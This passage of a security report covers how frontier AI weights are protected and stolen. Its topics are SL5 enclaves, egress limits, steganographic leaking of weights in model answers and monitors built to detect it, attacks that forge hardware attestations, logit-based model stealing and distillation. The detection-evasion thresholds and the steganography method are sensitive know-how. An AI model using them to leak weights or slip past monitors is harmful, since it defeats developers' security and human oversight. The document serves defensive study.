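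Inside the enclave, each AI chip would decrypt data only within the chip and encrypt it again before the surrounding computer could read it. The weights would still be readable inside the chip, so the draft also calls for protection against physical tampering. Current products don't meet all these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Existing chips also can't prevent an intruder from combining operations that the company approved individually into one that leaks data.

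People who enter the building are another risk. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels could enter the protected areas without an escort, and would have to work in pairs. The authors doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this, and ask whether governments would have to help.

An enclave of this kind could not run a public chatbot, because the draft prohibits outside connections and states that the network has no publicly accessible parts. Its main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may be worth more for internal research than as a product. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open question. The draft allows inference for the company's own staff but does not settle whether it could continue for anyone else.

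### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different SL5 facility, built only to run trained models. Leaving out training simplifies the job considerably, because engineers can remove every feature that inference doesn't need. The design protects the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send.

Operators first divide the system into separate areas, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically gain access to the rest. For example, the machines that receive users' requests don't need to store any weights.

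Traffic then passes through data diodes, which are hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. An ordinary network cable that brings in a request could also carry the weights out, but a diode on the incoming path makes this physically impossible. The answer still has to leave, so a service built this way needs a separate outgoing path, which engineers can restrict and monitor closely.

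The design uses formally verified protocols where data crosses from one area to another. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system does what its specification requires. This can rule out whole classes of programming error, such as those that let a malformed message make the receiving computer run an attacker's code. But a proof covers only what the specification includes. If the specification allows any text of up to 1,000 words to leave, a text with stolen data hidden in its wording could still get out.

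These protections have drawbacks. The software is fixed, so the operator can't keep changing it as commercial providers do. Limited connectivity would make it difficult to offer tools such as web search, and restricted physical access would slow down repairs. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so much engineering remains before anyone can test that claim.

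### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It is useful because the weights are much larger than most answers. Copying S bytes over a connection that carries R bits per second takes 8S/R seconds, since each byte has eight bits.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours. If the operator limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, giving the security team much more time to notice the intrusion.

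That cap would be too low for a popular service. If a service produces 100,000 tokens per second across all customers, at about four bytes of text per token, its answers alone take up 3.2 megabits per second.

| Total outgoing rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 3.2 megabits per second (100,000 tokens per second) | 29 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

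With a cap of one megabit per second, this service could send only about 31,000 tokens per second, less than a third of what its customers want. A provider therefore has to set the cap high enough to send its answers, and that minimum rises as the service grows. Rinberg and colleagues describe a provider with about 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 2.9 million tokens per second, and a thief who could use all of that traffic would have the whole model in a day.

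The cap also has to apply to all the servers together. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who takes control of 10,000 servers and has each one leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. No single server would send much, but the attacker could finish before anyone had time to respond.

Thiergart and colleagues likewise say that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest removing reasoning tokens before an answer crosses the boundary, which could greatly reduce the output because the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. But providers that return the reasoning in encrypted blocks lose most of this reduction, because the blocks have to leave the data centre too. Well-encrypted data also looks random, so a monitor without the key couldn't tell whether a block contained reasoning or stolen weights.

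Slowing a theft gives the security team more time and reduces the value of the stolen weights. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can react, leaks over days or weeks that a security team might interrupt, and leaks over months or years, after which the model may be out of date. Egress limits are meant to leave attackers with only the slowest option. The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. For instance, storing each weight in four bits rather than eight would halve the time but somewhat reduce the stolen model's quality.

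The times for the busy service assume that stolen data replaces every byte of every answer, so customers would receive gibberish and complain within minutes. To avoid notice, a thief would have to hide the data in answers that still made sense, which is much slower.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. At many points in an answer, a language model could reasonably continue with any of several tokens. A server under an attacker's control could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the bits. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or strange wording, but these answers would read normally.

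Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to detect this. The software chooses between words such as "big" and "large" using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In Gumbel-max sampling, a common method, it picks the token i with the highest value of z_i/T + g_i, where z_i is the token's logit, T is a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and g_i is a random number derived from the seed. Anyone who has the model, the input and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

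In this system, the provider logs each input, output and seed. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation for a random sample of these records. If the server gets "big" where the customer received "large", the answer is suspicious. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once rather than one after another.

Honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the result slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties, so the system can only limit the leak. If the checker would accept any of k tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log2(k) bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and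 one bit for two.

The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker trying to avoid detection could hide stolen weights in less than 0.5% of the information in the answers. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so copying a 1 TB model from the provider with 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days rather than one.

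This is a strong result, but the paper gives the false alarm rate as below 10^-2 (1%) in one place and as 10^-2 % (0.01%) in another. If a provider checked 100,000 tokens per second, the lower rate would produce about ten false alarms a second, and the higher one up to 1,000. Checking only a sample would reduce the number of false alarms, but the provider would still need a good way to combine the evidence before asking anyone to investigate.

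The result also holds only if the trusted server and the logs are secure and the attacker can't predict which answers the provider will check. The attacker must have no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk or sending signals through the timing of the answers. An intruder with enough access to control an inference server might well be able to violate some of these conditions.

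Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 method against an attacker who can't see the seed. Their rule raised an alarm at the first token that was both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top eight choices. It missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers, because the attacker used only tokens near the top of the list, while honest servers occasionally picked a lower-ranked token that the check didn't reproduce. Rinberg and colleagues had let each provider decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm, so these results show that one simple rule failed rather than the whole method.

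The newer method accumulates evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets the weight given to each answer. The monitor keeps seven such scores, for mismatches ranging from near-ties to clear differences, and averages them. With honest traffic, the average isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in estimating q, the researchers put the total chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%, however long the monitor runs.

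This method caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can calculate where the near-ties are and change only those tokens. The monitor always caught such an attacker sending 0.0258 bits per token with Qwen3-32B, but never caught one sending 0.0304 bits per token with Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after 250 answers.

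At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 80 years from the service with 100,000 tokens per second, and nearly three years even from the provider with 1 TB of traffic a day. But a secret as small as a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from a backup would need only that key to decrypt them.

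The limit on false alarms holds only while the traffic resembles the honest answers used to set up the monitor. A public service constantly gets new kinds of requests, and attackers can choose their own prompts, so the provider would have to recalibrate the monitor regularly. Neither study tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### What outsiders know about developers' security

Companies say little about how well they protect their weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one company as saying that it offers its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". This explains why the company hosts its models, but not how hard it would be to break into the servers.

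In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies and said none of it was public. She also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own work machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Egress limits at the data centre don't protect those copies.

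Some evidence suggests that developers take the problem seriously. The SL5 draft thanks the heads of security at OpenAI and several other organisations, and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though it notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies of hidden weights. But those studies used open-weight models, and employees' interest in a protection is weak evidence that their company has installed it.

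Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. RAND acknowledged this in 2024, but argued that companies shouldn't make these decisions entirely alone when a theft could harm the public. Shared security levels offer a compromise, because a company could tell a regulator that it meets SL3 and let an auditor check, without publishing the details.

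Even a company with excellent weight security could lose other valuable secrets. Thiergart warned that a new training method might be only a few lines of code, which would pass through any limit on outbound data unnoticed. She gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Publicly known leaks of leading models are rare. In 2024, RAND counted one clear case, a Meta language model in 2023, and one arguable case, a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at an inference server. Meta had given copies of its model to outside researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

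## Can a model run on another party's hardware without exposing its weights?

Mistral's model leaked after the company had given it to a customer, but developers still have reasons to risk putting models on other parties' hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models on their clouds and sell access to them, which is called partner-hosted deployment. A bank or government department may want a model in its own building because its rules forbid sending records elsewhere. A model in a phone, car or factory machine may need to answer without waiting for a distant server. Whoever controls these machines could normally copy the weights from memory.

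Confidential inference is meant to keep the weights from being exposed by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to design such a system.

### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties. The model owner, usually the developer, wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, the person or company that sends requests, wants to hide the requests and the answers. The service provider, which owns the machines, wants to be able to assure the others that it can't read their secrets.

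When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the developer, the bank is the data owner and Amazon is the service provider. If the bank runs a model in its own building, it is both data owner and service provider. The developer may also want to hide the model's reasoning from a partner's customers, which takes separate measures.

The weights and the request both have to be readable while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on data that stays encrypted, but it isn't yet practical for large models. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead keeps both inside one protected area, where the hardware also disables debugging tools that could inspect a running program.

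### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to install a model in a bank's data centre. It first encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a system that stores keys and releases them under fixed rules. The encrypted file can sit on an ordinary disk. Starting the model then takes six steps:

1. The bank's server starts a small program, the loader, in the protected area and gives it the encrypted weights.
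2. The hardware measures what it has loaded. The measurement is a hash of the loader and the software beneath it, so any change to the code produces a different result.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can decrypt it.
4. The hardware puts the measurement and the public key into an attestation, and signs it with a secret key that the bank shouldn't be able to read.
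5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The loader decrypts the key and then the weights inside the protected memory, and the model can start answering.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* points out that attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Because the loader already has the key after that, a developer can't stop the bank later just by refusing to release it.

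An attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology. A loader with a bug could pass the check and still leak the weights.

All the parties therefore need to inspect the loader. They can, because it contains no secrets and receives them only once it is running. But if only one party compiled the loader, that party could add a hidden function that copies out weights or prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the resulting programs are identical.

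In a partner cloud, the developer can most easily store the key in the cloud company's own key service, but the cloud company could then technically use the key itself. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could also change that service's rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid both problems by running a key service on its own machines, though this is harder to build well. It can also generate and keep the key inside the TEE, which RAND requires for SL4 and SL5.

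Developers also have to withdraw old approvals. If a developer finds a flaw in one version of the loader but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start that version and use the flaw to get the weights.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

The steps above protect memory attached to a computer's main processor, but large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). The weights have to travel from the processor to these chips, and someone could intercept them on the way.

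Some accelerators can protect the weights themselves. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in private memory, encrypt the output and sign their own attestations. In one version, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 have built-in protection, and the B200 can also encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs.

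If an accelerator lacks these features, engineers can bridge to it from the processor's TEE. They either configure the hardware so that only the protected program can use the accelerator, or treat the whole virtual machine (a simulated computer within a physical one) as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging isn't fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Protecting a whole virtual machine also means trusting its operating system, which gives attackers more code to search for flaws.

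### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests models on the same machine with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests two smaller models on the older H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also uses an H100, but repeatedly moves different models in and out of its memory.

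| Test | Reduction in output with protection on |
|---|---|
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model, tuned software | About 3% |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| One H100, repeatedly switching models | About 31–41% |

The H100 figures in the table are the difference in speed divided by the normal speed. They are lower than the figures published by Wang et al. and Martínez Ibarra et al., who divided the difference by the slower speed. Users of the two smaller models also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

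Protection hardly slows the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since each piece of work that the CPU sends to a B200 GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer and the GPUs have to encrypt what they send one another. Tuned software reduces the first delay by bundling the many small pieces that standard software sends separately. Short answers are slowed proportionally more because most of the encrypted traffic between GPUs comes before the first token. With eight B200s, the slowdown was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

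A provider would have to buy about three extra machines per hundred to offset a 3% loss, and 54 to offset a 35% loss. NVIDIA reports speeds of up to 98% of normal on its Blackwell chips, which agrees with the better results. But NVIDIA sells these chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test of tuned software would be useful. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine at a time. They expect splitting a service across several machines to be harder, because protection blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different machines.

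### Attacks on the hardware

These speed tests did not check whether the protection works. Researchers have broken it several times since 2025, and some of their attacks cost very little.

One weakness is that servers always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same bytes, so someone watching the memory can recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They spent under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. By matching repeated values, they worked out a secret key behind the attestations of a fully updated Intel machine.

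With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different machine while running their own programs without protection. A dishonest bank could use the same method to make a developer's key service send it the key to the weights, without having to break their encryption.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another interposer in September. It makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. An attacker can install it in minutes. The researchers used it to forge attestations on Intel machines.

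Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so the repeated values will remain in those processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that attackers have to install an interposer on the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre. Physical security helps a developer that trusts a cloud company's guards, but it doesn't help much when the developer distrusts the building's owner, as it might when a bank hosts the model.

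Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected virtual machines' memory and forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts a root secret for attestation from AMD's Milan processors. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a way to interfere with protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors without reading the machines' memory.

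Manufacturers can fix many software flaws, but not always quickly. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD's fixes for two further attacks, Mior and Skyfall, are dated 12 August, but it plans to give server makers the full firmware in November and December. A developer can refuse to release keys to a machine until it has the fix, but the bank's service stops in the meantime.

Side channels are clues that a calculation leaks, such as its timing or the memory locations it uses. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a side-channel study of the same name, states that the study's techniques fall outside what AMD's protection is designed to stop, and advises programmers to write code that doesn't reveal secrets this way. Intel and AMD also exclude interposer attacks. A developer could therefore buy a product that works as its maker promises and still lose the weights to the machine's owner.

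Encrypted copies create a longer-term risk because a bank that keeps the file can wait for someone to find a new flaw. The model may be out of date by then, but the developer has no way to recall the file.

### MLCapsule and models at the edge

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) presented an early design for running a protected model offline. The user's computer proves by attestation that it is running the right program, and the developer then sends it the encrypted weights. After that, the computer needs no connection. The program counts requests and returns an error once the user has made as many as they paid for.

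The researchers wanted the user to learn no more about the weights than someone could learn by sending requests to an ordinary API. They proved that the design meets this goal if the encryption is secure and nobody can forge an attestation. The attacks on attestation break the second condition. Even if both conditions hold, the proof doesn't rule out learning about a model from its answers.

Intel's protected memory left only about 90 MB for the program, so MLCapsule could load a network one layer at a time. Two image-recognition networks took 1.55 and 2.16 times as long to run as they did without protection. A 1 TB model would have to be split into more than 11,000 pieces of 90 MB each. Hanzlik and colleagues warned against using the Intel processors of the time, because other researchers had already broken their protections.

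In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested a newer design from Arm, whose technology is in most phones. The design can protect a whole virtual machine, and it added at most 22% to the number of instructions needed to run a model. No chips with the feature existed yet, so they counted the instructions in a simulator, which can't reliably predict speed. Their largest language model had 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

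Edge devices are also the easiest to attack physically, because the attacker may own one. *Kraken* (2026) reports that a consumer GPU running a language model leaks information through electromagnetic signals that can be detected at a distance from the chip. The work is a proof of concept and did not extract a whole model. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model often changes only a small share of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only those.

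### Hiding requests from the developer

The same technology can protect users from the developer. A customer's program asks for an attestation, checks it and encrypts the request with the loader's public key. Neither the cloud company nor the developer can then read the request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that customers should be able to verify that the system doesn't save, copy or log their data in a way that lets anyone see it later.

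Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a deployed example, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple says the phone encrypts each request only for servers whose attestation matches software listed in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. The servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and Apple says it left out the remote login tools that its staff could use to read requests. Apple announced the system in 2024 for its own servers, so its main purpose was to hide users' data from Apple rather than a developer's weights from a partner.

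Meta's Private Processing offers similar protection for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists it among the systems affected by a weakness in how programs connect to a TEE. A user's device can check the attestation of a genuine server and still encrypt its data for an attacker's machine. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

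This kind of privacy conflicts with monitoring for misuse, because the provider's classifiers require access to the text. If the provider can't read or keep any text, someone asking for help with a biological weapon has the same privacy as a patient asking about a diagnosis.

A partner cloud can choose a weaker form of privacy by decrypting the request itself before passing it to the protected model. This hides the request from the developer but lets the partner look for misuse. The developer then depends on the partner to look for misuse well.

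### Classifiers inside the protected area

One proposed way to keep both privacy and monitoring is to run the classifiers inside the protected area, where the request is readable anyway. The classifier can then block a dangerous request without showing it to anyone. MLCapsule allowed for this in 2018. Its protected program could check the user's input before running the model, and MLCapsule also included a defence against people who try to copy a model by sending it many requests.

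This works best for requests that are dangerous on their own. To notice a pattern, the program has to remember earlier requests, and the machine's owner may be able to erase that memory. In MLCapsule, the owner could save an encrypted copy of the program's state and restore it later, which would reset the count of requests. Special hardware counters can prevent this, but they wouldn't help against someone who spreads a harmful project across several accounts and machines, because no single program would receive all the requests.

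The developer also needs some information to act on. The protected program could send out a single bit for each request, showing whether the classifier had flagged it, and the developer could suspend accounts with many flags. But staff couldn't read the requests to check whether the flags were correct, so they might not be able to tell a novelist writing about poison from a poisoner. They also couldn't use the requests to train a better classifier.

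Users would need to know what the classifier flags. If the developer publishes the classifier, attackers can practise against it until their requests pass. If the developer encrypts it like the model's weights, users can verify that only one bit leaves but not what the bit means, so the classifier might flag political opinions as well as weapons without their knowledge. An independent auditor could inspect it confidentially, but users would then have to trust the auditor, and each new version would need another inspection.

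Hanzlik and colleagues describe a way to keep the developer involved without showing it the request. Before each answer, the user sends the developer a hash of the request, and the protected program runs the model only after receiving the developer's signature on that hash. The developer can therefore count requests and cut off a user at any time, which it couldn't do if it had handed over a key it can't revoke. However, the developer can't judge an unfamiliar request from its hash, and the computer running the model has to be online. The hash also doesn't fully hide the request, because the developer can guess the text, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match.

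A bank is therefore a better candidate for private inference than a public chatbot with anonymous users. The bank's employees log in under their own names, and the bank can keep its own records and investigate a flagged request without sending the text to the developer. The developer must still rely on the bank to investigate its own staff.

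## What do a model's answers reveal about it?

Even a perfectly protected server has to send out answers computed with the model's weights. Someone who collects enough answers can work out facts about the architecture, such as how wide the model's layers are. Under some conditions, they can also reconstruct a small part of the weights. They can also use the answers to train another model to do much of what the original does, without knowing anything about its weights or architecture.

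### Finding the hidden size

The last step of a language model turns the hidden vector h, a list of d numbers, into the logits z, one for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The formula is z = W h, where W is a matrix (a table of weights) with d columns and V rows, one for each token. To get a token's logit, the software multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in h and adds up the results.

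The model's hidden size, d, is far smaller than V. In Meta's original LLaMA models, d is between 4,096 and 8,192, while V is 32,000. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference lets a customer work out d from the logits alone.

A customer sends three prompts to a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens (V = 4) and a hidden size of two (d = 2). The customer receives the logits, but not W or the hidden vectors.

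| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Logit for prompt C, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The logits for prompt C contain nothing new, because each one is twice the logit for B minus the logit for A. For "fish", that is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. The logits for any further prompt will also be a mixture of those for A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all four logits. In linear algebra terms, the table of logits has rank 2 however many prompts the customer adds, and this rank equals the model's hidden size.

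With a real model, the customer collects a column of logits for each of more than d random prompts and counts how many columns are independent. Rounding errors complicate the count, because a column that should be an exact mixture of the others comes out slightly different. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. The first d values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the number of values before the sharpest drop is d.

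"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimates the hidden dimension of six models for which it was already known. Five of the estimates were within one of the correct number. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768, and the paper reports that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Recovering the final layer

The logits also reveal most of the information in W. In the toy case, the customer can put the columns for A and B side by side to get a four-by-two matrix M. M equals WG, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The customer knows M but can't separate W from G.

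More queries can't determine whether the final layer is W or M, because a second model with M as its final layer could produce the hidden vector G⁻¹h wherever the original produces h. Its logits would be M G⁻¹h = W G G⁻¹h = W h, the same as the original's. For prompt C, its hidden vector would be (−1, 2), which again gives logits of 0, 5, 5 and −5. The attack therefore recovers the final layer only up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix.

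The last layer, W, is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the calculations there are non-linear and the rank argument no longer works. The hidden size may be more useful to a competitor, since it often rises with the total number of parameters, which many developers keep secret.

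### What the attack cost in 2024

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to up to 300 tokens to make them more or less likely, which helps keep answers to a fixed format.

These two features made it possible to recover every logit. The attack added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the most likely token without the bias. A log-probability is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so subtracting one from another cancels that amount. If the API returns log-probabilities y_i for token i and y_R for token R, their logits before the bias satisfy z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B. Repeating this with four new tokens at a time gives every logit relative to R's. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that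 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for these tests, confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't carry out the attacks whose costs are marked as estimates.

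These results are out of date. They apply to models available on 1 January 2024, and after the researchers contacted OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Customers of a typical hosted model now get probabilities for at most a few of the most likely tokens.

A provider can restrict access to the logits by removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or rejecting requests that use the bias and log-probabilities together. Rejecting the combination makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model just begins to output it, and the size of the bias shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one.

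### Response times

An airline's assistant sends the same system prompt with every request. Many providers use prompt caching to avoid reprocessing such text. They store the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The model then produces its first token sooner, and the customer can measure the difference.

If customers share a cache, a fast response may mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared 250 response times from this procedure with 250 for new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million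 tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among customers.

The audit also revealed an undisclosed architectural detail of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. When the researchers changed the end of a prompt, the responses were still fast but the numbers were different, so OpenAI was reusing its calculations for the beginning of the prompt rather than returning a stored answer. This works only if later tokens don't affect the calculations for earlier ones. Models with this property are called decoder-only. Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but embedding models can have other designs. Assuming that text-embedding-3-small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, it had to be decoder-only.

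The researchers couldn't use the method to read other people's prompts. An attacker would have to guess a prompt one token at a time, which requires detecting a single extra token in the cache, and the researchers couldn't do that reliably. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second measurement may detect only the attacker's first attempt.

At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache before the paper came out. Giving each user a separate cache protects their privacy but doesn't hide the model's architecture, because an attacker can run the test on their own prompts. To hide the architecture too, a provider has to turn off caching or delay the fast responses, so customers lose the extra speed.

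### How distillation works

A competitor can't do much with a model's width or its last layer. Distillation is a bigger commercial threat because it copies what the model can do.

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at programming. It writes tens of thousands of programming tasks, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

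For a task x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y_1 to y_n, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token and the sum runs over all n tokens. A token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a 90% chance adds only 0.1. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including for new tasks that resemble the old ones.

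A developer that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen tokens alone. An API customer usually has only the text, but that is still enough for distillation, and the student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

The teacher can also supply grades and tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and others who had it generate the tasks.

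### Why the copy may lack safeguards

The classifiers and customer checks around a hosted model aren't part of the model, so a student model can't acquire them by training on its answers. Whoever trains the student would have to build their own.

The student could learn some refusals, but only if its training data contains them. A company that wants programming ability will mostly send harmless programming tasks, which the teacher answers. The company also has a reason to discard any refusals, because they don't teach programming. The student may then know enough to write code that attacks a computer network without having learned to decline such a request.

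Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. This is a reasonable inference, though a company that distils a model can still do its own safety training. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). According to Anthropic, Zhipu extracted cybersecurity capabilities from American models, and a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The assessment doesn't establish how much of that capability came from distillation. A developer that reached the same level by itself and published the weights would create a similar risk.

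### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
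| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

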